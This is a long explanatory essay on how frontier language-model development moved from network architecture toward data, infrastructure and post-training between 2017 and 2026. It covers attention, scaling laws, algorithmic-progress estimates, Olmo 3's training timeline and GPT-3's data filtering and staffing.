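# How Frontier AI Work Moved from Architecture Research to Data, Infrastructure and Post-Training, 2017–2026

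## The kinds of work that go into a frontier model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on trillions of words of text and code, then train it further to answer questions, write programs and use tools. Frontier developers are the companies and laboratories whose models are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. Some of their staff design networks, while others collect and clean text, keep tens of thousands of chips working together, or write exercises to train a model in a particular skill.

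In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design that nearly all leading language models are still based on. According to a common account, a falling share of frontier effort and gains has since come from new architectures, and a rising share from data, infrastructure and post-training. Architecture is the design of the network, including its layers, how information passes between them and how much computation each piece of text receives. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that run training and serving across many chips. Post-training is the training that follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text.

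In *A New Alchemy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel gave an early version of this account, describing a new subfield whose members could treat the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network during training) and the training objective as "basically fixed".

Controlled experiments could overturn this account by tracing most of the savings in computation since 2017 to new network designs, as could company records showing that as large a share of staff designed networks in 2026 as in 2018. The account might also be right about the earlier years but not the later ones. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge credited data with most of the progress, but he also saw bigger changes of architecture at DeepSeek and Google than in the few years before.

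### Tokens, parameters, FLOP and loss

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a common word or a fragment of a longer one. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training consists of finding good values for them. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, and a widely used estimate is

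C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about four operations more.

Loss measures how well the model predicts. At every position in a text the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

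L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three successive tokens. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and the loss is their average, 1.386. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which here is exactly 4. The model's average uncertainty therefore equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. If further training raises the last probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.155 and the perplexity to about 3.2. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

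Researchers fit scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute, to measured losses. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls perplexity the company's main measure of pretraining progress. He also concedes that when a model learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers, its abilities rise drastically but its perplexity does not fall. Losses from two developers are directly comparable only if both measured them on the same text.

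### One model from idea to release

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, documents its models far more fully than any frontier developer does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a family of models together with the training data, code and intermediate versions. The larger size has 32 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, but it went through the same main steps as a bigger model.

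Architecture researchers first choose the network's number of layers, its width, and its form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others. They test their ideas on small models because a full-size trial costs too much.

The data staff build a data pipeline, the software and decisions that turn raw text into training data. Olmo 3's data staff gathered 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text, removed duplicates across the whole collection, and converted academic PDFs into plain text. They then decided how much to take from each source and which good documents to repeat, which produced a training set of about 6 trillion tokens.

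Evaluation staff are involved from the start. A small trial model often scores no better than chance on a hard test, so researchers can't use that score to tell whether one data mix is better than another. Ettinger and colleagues dealt with this by pooling related tests, finding substitute measures that pick up differences between small models, and discarding some tests whose scores were mostly noise.

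Then the long run starts, and infrastructure engineers keep it going. For the 32-billion-parameter model the timetable on Nvidia H100 chips was as follows.

| Stage | Tokens | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 days |
| Midtraining | two runs of 100 billion | 512 for each run | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion | 1,024 | about 1 day |
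| Post-training | not comparable | varied | about 9 days |

By the formula above, the pretraining row comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Over some 980,000 chip-hours, that is roughly 30% of the chips' theoretical peak. This falls within the 15 to 35% range that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes for pretraining at two Chinese companies. Chips lose the rest while they wait for memory or for one another, or while engineers restart a crashed run. A team that reduces these losses gets more training from the same hardware without changing the design or the data.

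Midtraining is a shorter stage that uses more specialised material, such as mathematics and code. The long-context stage teaches the model to handle documents of up to 65,000 tokens. The result is the base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training staff then take over. For the thinking version of Olmo 3, they fine-tuned the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and receives a reward based on its score. They ran each stage several times with different settings. Engineering mattered here too, since changes to the algorithm and the infrastructure made reinforcement learning four times as fast.

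After release, inference engineers run the model for its users, and the speed and price of each answer become pressing. To make answers faster and cheaper, Ettinger and colleagues trained a separate version that gives short, direct replies. Serving takes up a far larger share of the hardware at a frontier company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it used roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

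The whole Olmo 3 run took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers running the finished recipe once and excludes the research that produced the recipe, which can be a much larger job. Nathan Lambert worked on Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project at the same institute. He recalls in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that more than 20 authors spent about four months on it and evaluated around 1,000 versions of the model.

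### Raffel's five camps

Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, sorts the people who do this work by what they believe drives progress:

- The architecture and objective camp takes the data as given and looks for cleverer networks and training methods.
- The pretraining data camp thinks a model's basic abilities come from its text, and so filters, rephrases and cleans.
- The post-training camp turns base models into systems that answer, use tools and carry out tasks.
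- The engineering camp makes larger runs possible and gets more computation out of existing chips.
- The context engineering camp leaves the model alone and changes only what goes into its input.

In these terms, the common account is that effort moved from the architecture camp to pretraining data, post-training and engineering. It leaves out context engineering, as well as the evaluation and risk-reduction camps that Raffel mentions at the end of his essay.

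He thinks many frontier models are built by semi-isolated teams divided along these lines, with each team handing its product to the next. But he doubts that the work can be separated this cleanly, and suspects that the division holds progress back. His counterexamples are research questions that belong to two areas at once. One is how to filter pretraining data to suit the skills that post-training will later draw out. Another is how to change the Transformer to suit the hardware better, which could count equally as architecture or engineering.

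Midtraining is hard to classify as either base-model training or post-training. The term had no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working definition of it as an intermediate phase with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. Ettinger and colleagues count midtraining as part of base-model training, but they include instructions and written-out reasoning in its data to prepare for post-training. Counting it as post-training instead would change the apparent balance of effort between the two.

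Some people also do more than one kind of work. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open language models, lists its contributors under separate headings for pretraining, post-training, evaluation, and inference and integration. Three people each appear under three of the four. An open project may be more loosely organised than a large company, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google.

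Other evidence, however, favours a clean division between architecture and data in small-scale pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven text collections. Adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in test scores, which means that better recipes helped about equally whichever text collection was used. But the experiment did not include post-training, and most of Raffel's doubts concern later stages or hardware.

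### Four meanings of "shift of effort"

Effort can mean the hours people work, the compute a company uses, the sources of improvement in its models, or the subjects its researchers publish on. Writers describing the shift away from architecture research often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

**Staff time.** Lambert guesses that curating data takes most of the working hours in a training project. Nvidia's report on its open models, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), credits 68 people under pretraining data alone. Credits are a crude guide to hours, though, and several of the 68 also appear under architecture. Headcount is also biased toward data work. Lambert explains that a company can easily enlarge the teams that acquire data and build evaluations, but the few people who make the final decisions on architecture and data are a bottleneck that more hiring does not relieve.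 A growing laboratory will therefore add many data staff even if a good architecture remains just as valuable. Frontier companies keep the structure of their training teams secret, so outsiders have had to draw up their own lists of the work, as in Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026).

Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rest went to testing architectures and how much to testing data, the split that matters for the common account.

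Even the OpenAI total of $5 billion is partly a guess. Epoch AI based it on figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and assumed that the company spread its research costs over two years. Final training runs can also shrink while total spending grows. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the final run shrank from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, while OpenAI's projected research and development compute spending rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year.

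**Source of capability gains.** Researchers usually express a gain as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method's result. Two studies using this measure seem to disagree about where the gains came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. Patel and Han find that between 2019 and 2025 better data brought a 12-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

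Different starting points explain most of the conflict. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their results exclude the large gain from adopting that architecture, while Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. The two results are compatible with one large gain from architecture early on and smaller gains afterwards. I would not rely on the exact figures, since Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from models of at most 29 million parameters, and Patel and Han's largest runs used about a hundred-thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining compute.

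Gains from increased compute are hard to credit to one kind of work. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and found that differences in training compute explain 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. One could credit those gains to money, or to the infrastructure staff who made the larger runs work. Patel and Han would also give architecture some credit, because they think the main value of new model designs was to let developers use more compute without training breaking down or becoming impossibly slow. A small experiment that measures efficiency at a fixed budget misses almost all of that benefit.

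**The content of publications** is the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread. A company that releases a model's parameters has to reveal the architecture too, or nobody could run the model. It can still withhold the training data, and Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open work on reinforcement learning builds on models whose makers did so. A technical report can therefore focus on architecture even when most of the staff work on data. Companies that offer only a paid service need not disclose either, and they may stop publishing on a subject because it has become too valuable to share. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that laboratories have typically treated pretraining losses as trade secrets. When OpenAI published its own in 2026, no comparable figures from its rivals were available.

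## The Transformer and the architecture changes that followed it

Before 2017 most leading translation systems were recurrent neural networks, such as the LSTM. A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that changes at every step. It can't start on the tenth token until it has finished the ninth, which wastes much of a chip that could do thousands of multiplications at once. Information from the first word can also be lost during the later updates, before the network reaches the last word.

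Researchers had already added attention to recurrent translation networks, so that the part writing the translation could draw directly on any word of the original. Others had replaced recurrence with convolution, which handles all positions at once but needs more steps to connect words that are further apart. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network that carries information between positions through attention alone, without recurrence or convolution.

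### How attention works

The Transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard version. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine how much weight one token gives to another, and the value is the content that passes between them. For each token the layer does the following:

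1. It takes the dot product of the token's query with every token's key, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives one score per token.
2. It divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the query. Here d_k is 64, so the divisor is 8.
3. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. This operation, the softmax, gives positive weights that add up to 1.
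4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

With the queries, keys and values of a whole sentence stacked in matrices Q, K and V, the four steps become

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

Suppose a token's scores against three tokens are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first token would get a weight of 0.9997. Small changes to the scores would then barely alter the output, so the gradients used in training would be very small. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why earlier versions without the division did badly with long query vectors.

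The standard Transformer runs eight of these computations in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, and joins the results. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately, widening its vector to 2,048 numbers, setting the negative ones to zero and shrinking it back to 512. Six such layers process the source sentence and six more produce the translation. A mask stops each position in the translation from using later ones. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the network adds sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position.

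The computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the sentence length, because the layer compares every token with every other. When a sentence has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, as was usually the case in translation, an attention layer still needs fewer operations than a recurrent one, and it can do them all at once.

### Eight GPUs for three and a half days

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on public collections of translated sentences, with 4.5 million pairs for English–German and 36 million for English–French. They used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors (GPUs). The base model took 12 hours to train, and a larger one with 213 million parameters took three and a half days.

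"Attention Is All You Need" reports translation quality in BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On English–German, the large model scored 28.4, against 26.36 for the best earlier system, a combination of several convolutional networks. The base model scored 27.3 with about a twentieth of that system's training compute. The results were closer on English–French, where the large model scored 41.8 according to the abstract and the results table (the running text has 41.0), against 41.29 for the best earlier combination, which used about 50 times as much compute. The base model scored lower than several older systems on English–French.

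The paper also reports ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a design at a time. There are 18 variants of the base model, of which these are some:

| Change to the base model | BLEU | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 65 |
| One attention computation per layer instead of eight | 24.9 | 65 |
| Thirty-two instead of eight | 25.4 | 65 |
| Queries and keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | 58 |
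| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 | 36 |
| Feed-forward step twice as wide | 26.2 | 90 |
| No dropout (random switching-off of parts during training) | 24.6 | 65 |
| Learned position vectors instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 | 65 |

These scores come from a development set, so they aren't comparable with the final results. The table has one score for each variant and no measure of how much scores vary between repeated runs. Differences of 0.1 therefore mean little, but the two-point loss from removing layers is clear.

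A small team could settle the question because a full-size test took little compute. Training the large model took 672 GPU-hours. Pretraining Olmo 3 took more than a thousand times as many chip-hours, on much faster chips. If every variant took about as long as the base model, one machine could have trained all 18 in nine days. The data and scoring method were public, so new results could be compared directly with earlier ones. Most importantly, the experimental model was itself the best translation system of its day, so researchers didn't have to guess whether a result from a small trial would hold at full size.

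Even for the Transformer, architecture was only part of the work. A note on the eight authors' contributions credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence and Noam Shazeer with the scaled form of attention. Their co-authors Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on a software library that greatly sped up the research.

### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

Over the next three years researchers proposed many changes to the Transformer, but few appeared in widely used models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tried to find out why. They reimplemented the changes in one codebase and compared 51 variants with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters, about the size of the large 2017 Transformer.

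All but a few variants had roughly the same number of parameters or operations as the standard model. The researchers trained each on 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each from scratch on English–German translation. They kept the learning rate and other settings the same, apart from a different optimizer for a few variants. They repeated the first eighth of pretraining five times to see how much chance affected the loss.

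Fifteen of the 51 variants finished pretraining with a lower loss than the standard model's 1.838, but only seven improved on it by 0.035 or more. Four of the seven replaced the simple function inside the feed-forward step with a gated one, in which one set of numbers scales another. The other three added many parameters but used only some of them for each token. One of these, product key memory, ran at a fourteenth of the standard model's speed because the software ran it inefficiently. A design found by an automated architecture search did slightly worse than the standard model.

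The shared settings may have favored the standard design, since people had spent years choosing them for it. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should not depend on careful retuning, and that the settings should have suited a few variants by chance. They also tried retuning one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Trying 25 configurations lowered its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. This single test is weak evidence about the other variants. Narang and colleagues also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the reimplemented code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

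"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" concludes that improvements often fail to carry over from one implementation or application to another. Several of the changes that did help came from the same codebase the study used, which suggests that small implementation details matter a great deal.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes. Their standard model had 1.2 billion parameters and already included a gated feed-forward step. They judged each change by average accuracy on 12 tests. Because some of 19 changes will look good by luck, they required stronger statistical evidence than a single comparison would need. Two changes passed, five were clearly harmful, and the other 12 could not be clearly distinguished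 from the standard model.

Softpick, the better of the two, gives zero weight to tokens with below-average scores, and it raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The other, HybridNorm, improved the smaller model, but training with it failed at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. A change that replaced the softmax altogether raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut accuracy by 16 percentage points, so it would have seemed nearly harmless from the loss alone.

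Zhao and colleagues did no retuning either, and they concede that HybridNorm might have succeeded with different settings. Their test is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. All the variants used almost exactly the same number of operations per training step, and the selection left out designs that replace the Transformer's attention with something that needs less computation. The result therefore covers changes meant to improve a model for a fixed amount of computation, and provides little evidence about changes meant to reduce the computation needed to run it.

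The tests took fairly little compute. A 3-billion-parameter run used 16 chips for about three days, or some 1,150 chip-hours, less than twice what the large Transformer needed in 2017. But the gap in size between such tests and the best models of the day had grown. Success at 1.2 billion parameters didn't guarantee success at 3 billion, and frontier models were far larger than either.

### Measuring improvement in compute

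Researchers compare different kinds of improvements using the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3. In general, a new method with a gain of f(C) needs compute C / f(C) to match the old method's performance with compute C.

The gain is written as a function of C because it can depend on the amount of compute. A scale-independent improvement saves the same proportion of compute in runs of any size, so one number is enough to describe its gain. The proportion saved by a scale-dependent improvement changes with the size of the run, so a figure for its gain is meaningless without the amount of compute.

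Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the total gain from published results. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose scores on three standard collections of text were available. They then fitted a scaling law in which each passing year acts like an increase in parameters and data:

L = A / (N e^(aY))^α + B / (D e^(bY))^β

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and training tokens, Y is the number of years since a reference date, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data, with a and b giving the yearly rate of improvement. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed even more to the lower losses.

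However, the smooth yearly improvement is built into the formula. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could differ, as they would if one design benefited more from scale than another. Those versions predicted held-out results almost as well, so the historical data aren't enough to show whether progress came from a steady stream of small inventions or from one large invention whose benefit grew with compute.

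Gundlach and colleagues tested these possibilities by training models themselves. They began with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters:

- Normalising the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87.
- A newer optimizer gave 1.67.
- A newer way of marking positions, rotary encoding, gave 1.44.
- A gated feed-forward step gave 1.17.
- The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

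Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in compute from the LSTM to the modern Transformer. The measured reduction was 7.9-fold. For the changes made after 2017 alone, the predicted reduction was 3.55-fold and the measured one was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think the parts of a modern design depend on one another, so removing one loses more efficiency than adding it originally gained. If they are right, multiplying the gains claimed in a series of papers will overestimate progress.

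### An advantage that grows with compute

The figure of 7.9 applies to very small training runs. To see how it changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They took 1.9 as the loss that no model can get below on this text, and fitted a curve to the rest:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

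The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two expressions equal gives the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's at the same loss. This ratio grows in proportion to C raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the ratio was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77, not far from the 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the same change.

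By contrast, a Transformer without the later changes had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from those changes as independent of scale. That is a reasonable simplification within their experiments, but over a millionfold increase in compute, even this small difference would raise the gain by roughly 80%.

The 2017 Transformer became more valuable every year without anyone improving it, because developers kept training larger models. The apparent rate of progress therefore depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of identically designed models, each trained with more compute than the last. The series seems to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs trained on the same budgets, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

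### Where the 88% comes from

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it. One is the move to the Transformer. The other is the Chinchilla rule, a better way of dividing compute between parameters and data. The percentage is a share of logarithms:

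| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else in the total | 2.6 | 0.95 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total are measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain of 3,360 times is between 11 and 12 doublings, and the Transformer supplied about eight and a half of them. A gain of 2.6 times is only a 12% share on this scale, but it would cut a $100 million training bill to less than $40 million.

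Only the first row is purely architectural. The Chinchilla rule does not change the network design, and its gain of 3.7 falls within the two- to fourfold saving that Ho and colleagues had calculated. The third row combines later adjustments with an assumed gain of 2 from mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. On these figures, architecture research produced most of the improvement up to 2023, but nearly all of that came from one invention, the Transformer.

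### How firm is the estimate?

The shares are more reliable than the total. Judging by the stated numbers of parameters and tokens, the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation to nearly five orders of magnitude more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the curve at its measured value for 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less careful way of varying it gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The same two changes made up most of the gain in both cases.

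The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that more tuning might improve the LSTM's curve. But their training sequences were only 128 tokens long, so the experiment hardly tested attention's advantage over long distances.

The total excludes better training data because Gundlach and colleagues judged the published estimates too uncertain. Those estimates were a gain of up to 3-fold from data and 1.68-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. This omission may explain part of the gap between their 3,360-fold total and the 22,000-fold gain they derive from Ho and colleagues' trend. Adding the 12-fold data gain from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* lowers the Transformer's share from 72% to about 55%. This is only a rough check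 because the 12-fold figure comes from test scores, covers 2019 to 2025, and may not hold for large models.

The same 2026 experiment found that model recipes and data together produced a 1.57-fold gain a year, about half the threefold yearly gain in Ho's estimates. Its runs were small, so they would have missed much of any benefit that grows with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates of this kind nearly tenfold.

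Forethought, a research group, replied in August 2026 with *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which accepts the main finding but suggests that it may not go far enough. It cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts also grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but both are well above the assumed factor of 2. With the lower estimate, mixture of experts would account for about a fifth of the logarithmic total. Architecture would then have produced a second substantial gain after the Transformer, which the small trials behind the common account could easily have missed.

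Forethought also shows how much of the progress depended on larger compute budgets. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it cites a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but only a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gains can also shrink with scale. According to one paper Forethought cites, filtering the training data helps small models but becomes counterproductive with enough compute.

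All these estimates concern pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues leave out reinforcement learning and instruction training, and Ho and colleagues exclude post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning also produces bigger gains in larger models, since a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. No one has yet measured how that gain varies with compute.

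## GPT-3 and Chinchilla: enlarging a fixed design

The Transformer's lead over older networks grew with compute, which gave developers a reason to keep the design and enlarge it. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI offered them a way to predict the results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D or the compute C, provided the other two weren't holding it back:

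L ∝ 1/N^0.076, L ∝ 1/D^0.095, L ∝ 1/C^0.050

Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. This 5% reduction is modest, but the trend held over a more than millionfold range.

Kaplan and colleagues also varied the network's shape while keeping the number of parameters fixed. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. By their formula, about 50% more parameters would make up a 3% difference. Shape therefore had some effect, but a developer who could train a network with a hundred times as many parameters had little reason to spend months adjusting it.

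This result applies only to the proportions of the Transformer, not to architecture in general. The same researchers also trained LSTMs, which predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but predicted later ones less accurately.

The most influential part of "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was its advice on how to use compute. For every tenfold increase in compute, the paper recommended a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data, and it advised stopping training well before the loss levelled off. It suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." The paper acknowledged that none of its formulas had a solid theory behind them, and that two of them would contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, so at least one had to fail by then.

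### Sutton's argument and a difficulty with it

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, had made a general case for this kind of research ten months earlier. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that exploit computation had proved by far the most effective in 70 years of AI research. He attributed this to the exponentially falling price of computation. Far more computation becomes available soon after a typical project ends, but researchers tend to work as if the amount were fixed, in which case building human knowledge into a system is one of the few ways to improve it.

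A serious objection is that general methods differ in how much they gain from computation. An LSTM is about as general as a Transformer, since neither contains rules of grammar and both learn from whatever text they receive. But in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM fell further behind the Transformer as compute grew, so the larger gains from added compute depended on someone first inventing the Transformer.

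Sutton's lesson is a good argument against building human knowledge into a network, but a much weaker one against architecture research. His defenders can fairly reply that, in hindsight, the Transformer is the kind of method he recommended. But a researcher could not have used the lesson to choose which of several general methods to enlarge. Researchers have to design those methods and test them at more than one size to find out.

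### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the scaling predictions at great expense in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They reused the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, including its starting values for the parameters, its placement of normalisation and its way of splitting text into tokens. The only change they list is that they alternated layers using full attention with layers using a form that takes less compute and covers mainly nearby tokens.

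GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The earlier work had found that a network's shape hardly affected the loss, so Brown and colleagues chose the depth and width that would balance the load across their GPUs. They also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. The loss followed the predicted curve for another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight deviation.

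The larger model could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, without further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with examples. The best system trained specifically for such questions, which could also look up documents, scored 68.0%. But GPT-3 did little better than guessing on ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

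Brown and colleagues called the algorithmic innovation of the previous two years "enormous" and thought some of it would very likely improve GPT-3. They left it out, partly to keep the large model simple to build. GPT-3's success therefore showed how much could be achieved by enlarging an existing design, but it did not rule out gains from better designs.

### Filtering Common Crawl

Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 and ended with 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens.

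First they trained a simple classifier to distinguish curated text, such as Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended, from unfiltered Common Crawl. It gave each page a score s between 0 and 1. They then compared the score with a random number, in such a way that

probability of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − s)⁹.

A page with a score of 1 was always kept, one with 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, and one with 0.5 had a 2.6% chance. Even a page with a score of 0 had a 1 in 512 chance, so the filter let in some text unlike the curated examples. OpenAI then removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank the collections by about 10% on average.

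Finally, they added the curated collections and gave them extra weight. Common Crawl supplied 82% of the available tokens but 60% of those used in training. The training run covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

Brown and colleagues also tried to remove any training text that appeared in the tests they planned to use. A bug made the filter miss some overlaps, particularly in long documents such as books, and they discovered it after training. Fixing such a mistake would have taken a day with the base Transformer of 2017, but retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so they left several tests out of the paper.

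### Who built GPT-3

The paper lists what each of its 31 authors did. Sixteen worked on training software, on splitting the model across chips or on the computing clusters. Six of these are credited only with optimising the clusters. Eight people built the test tasks and the software for running them, and several others studied bias, misuse and policy.

Only two people, Ben Mann and Alec Radford, are credited with collecting, filtering and deduplicating the training data. The only credit for network design goes to Rewon Child and Scott Gray, for the sparse form of attention. In 2020, far more of the named staff already worked on infrastructure than on architecture, but no more worked on data than on architecture. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 three years later was much longer.

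*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says one participant compared work on large language models to particle accelerator experiments, which also need many people with different kinds of expertise.

### Three ways to divide a compute budget

Over the next two years, developers built much larger models but barely increased the training data. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens.

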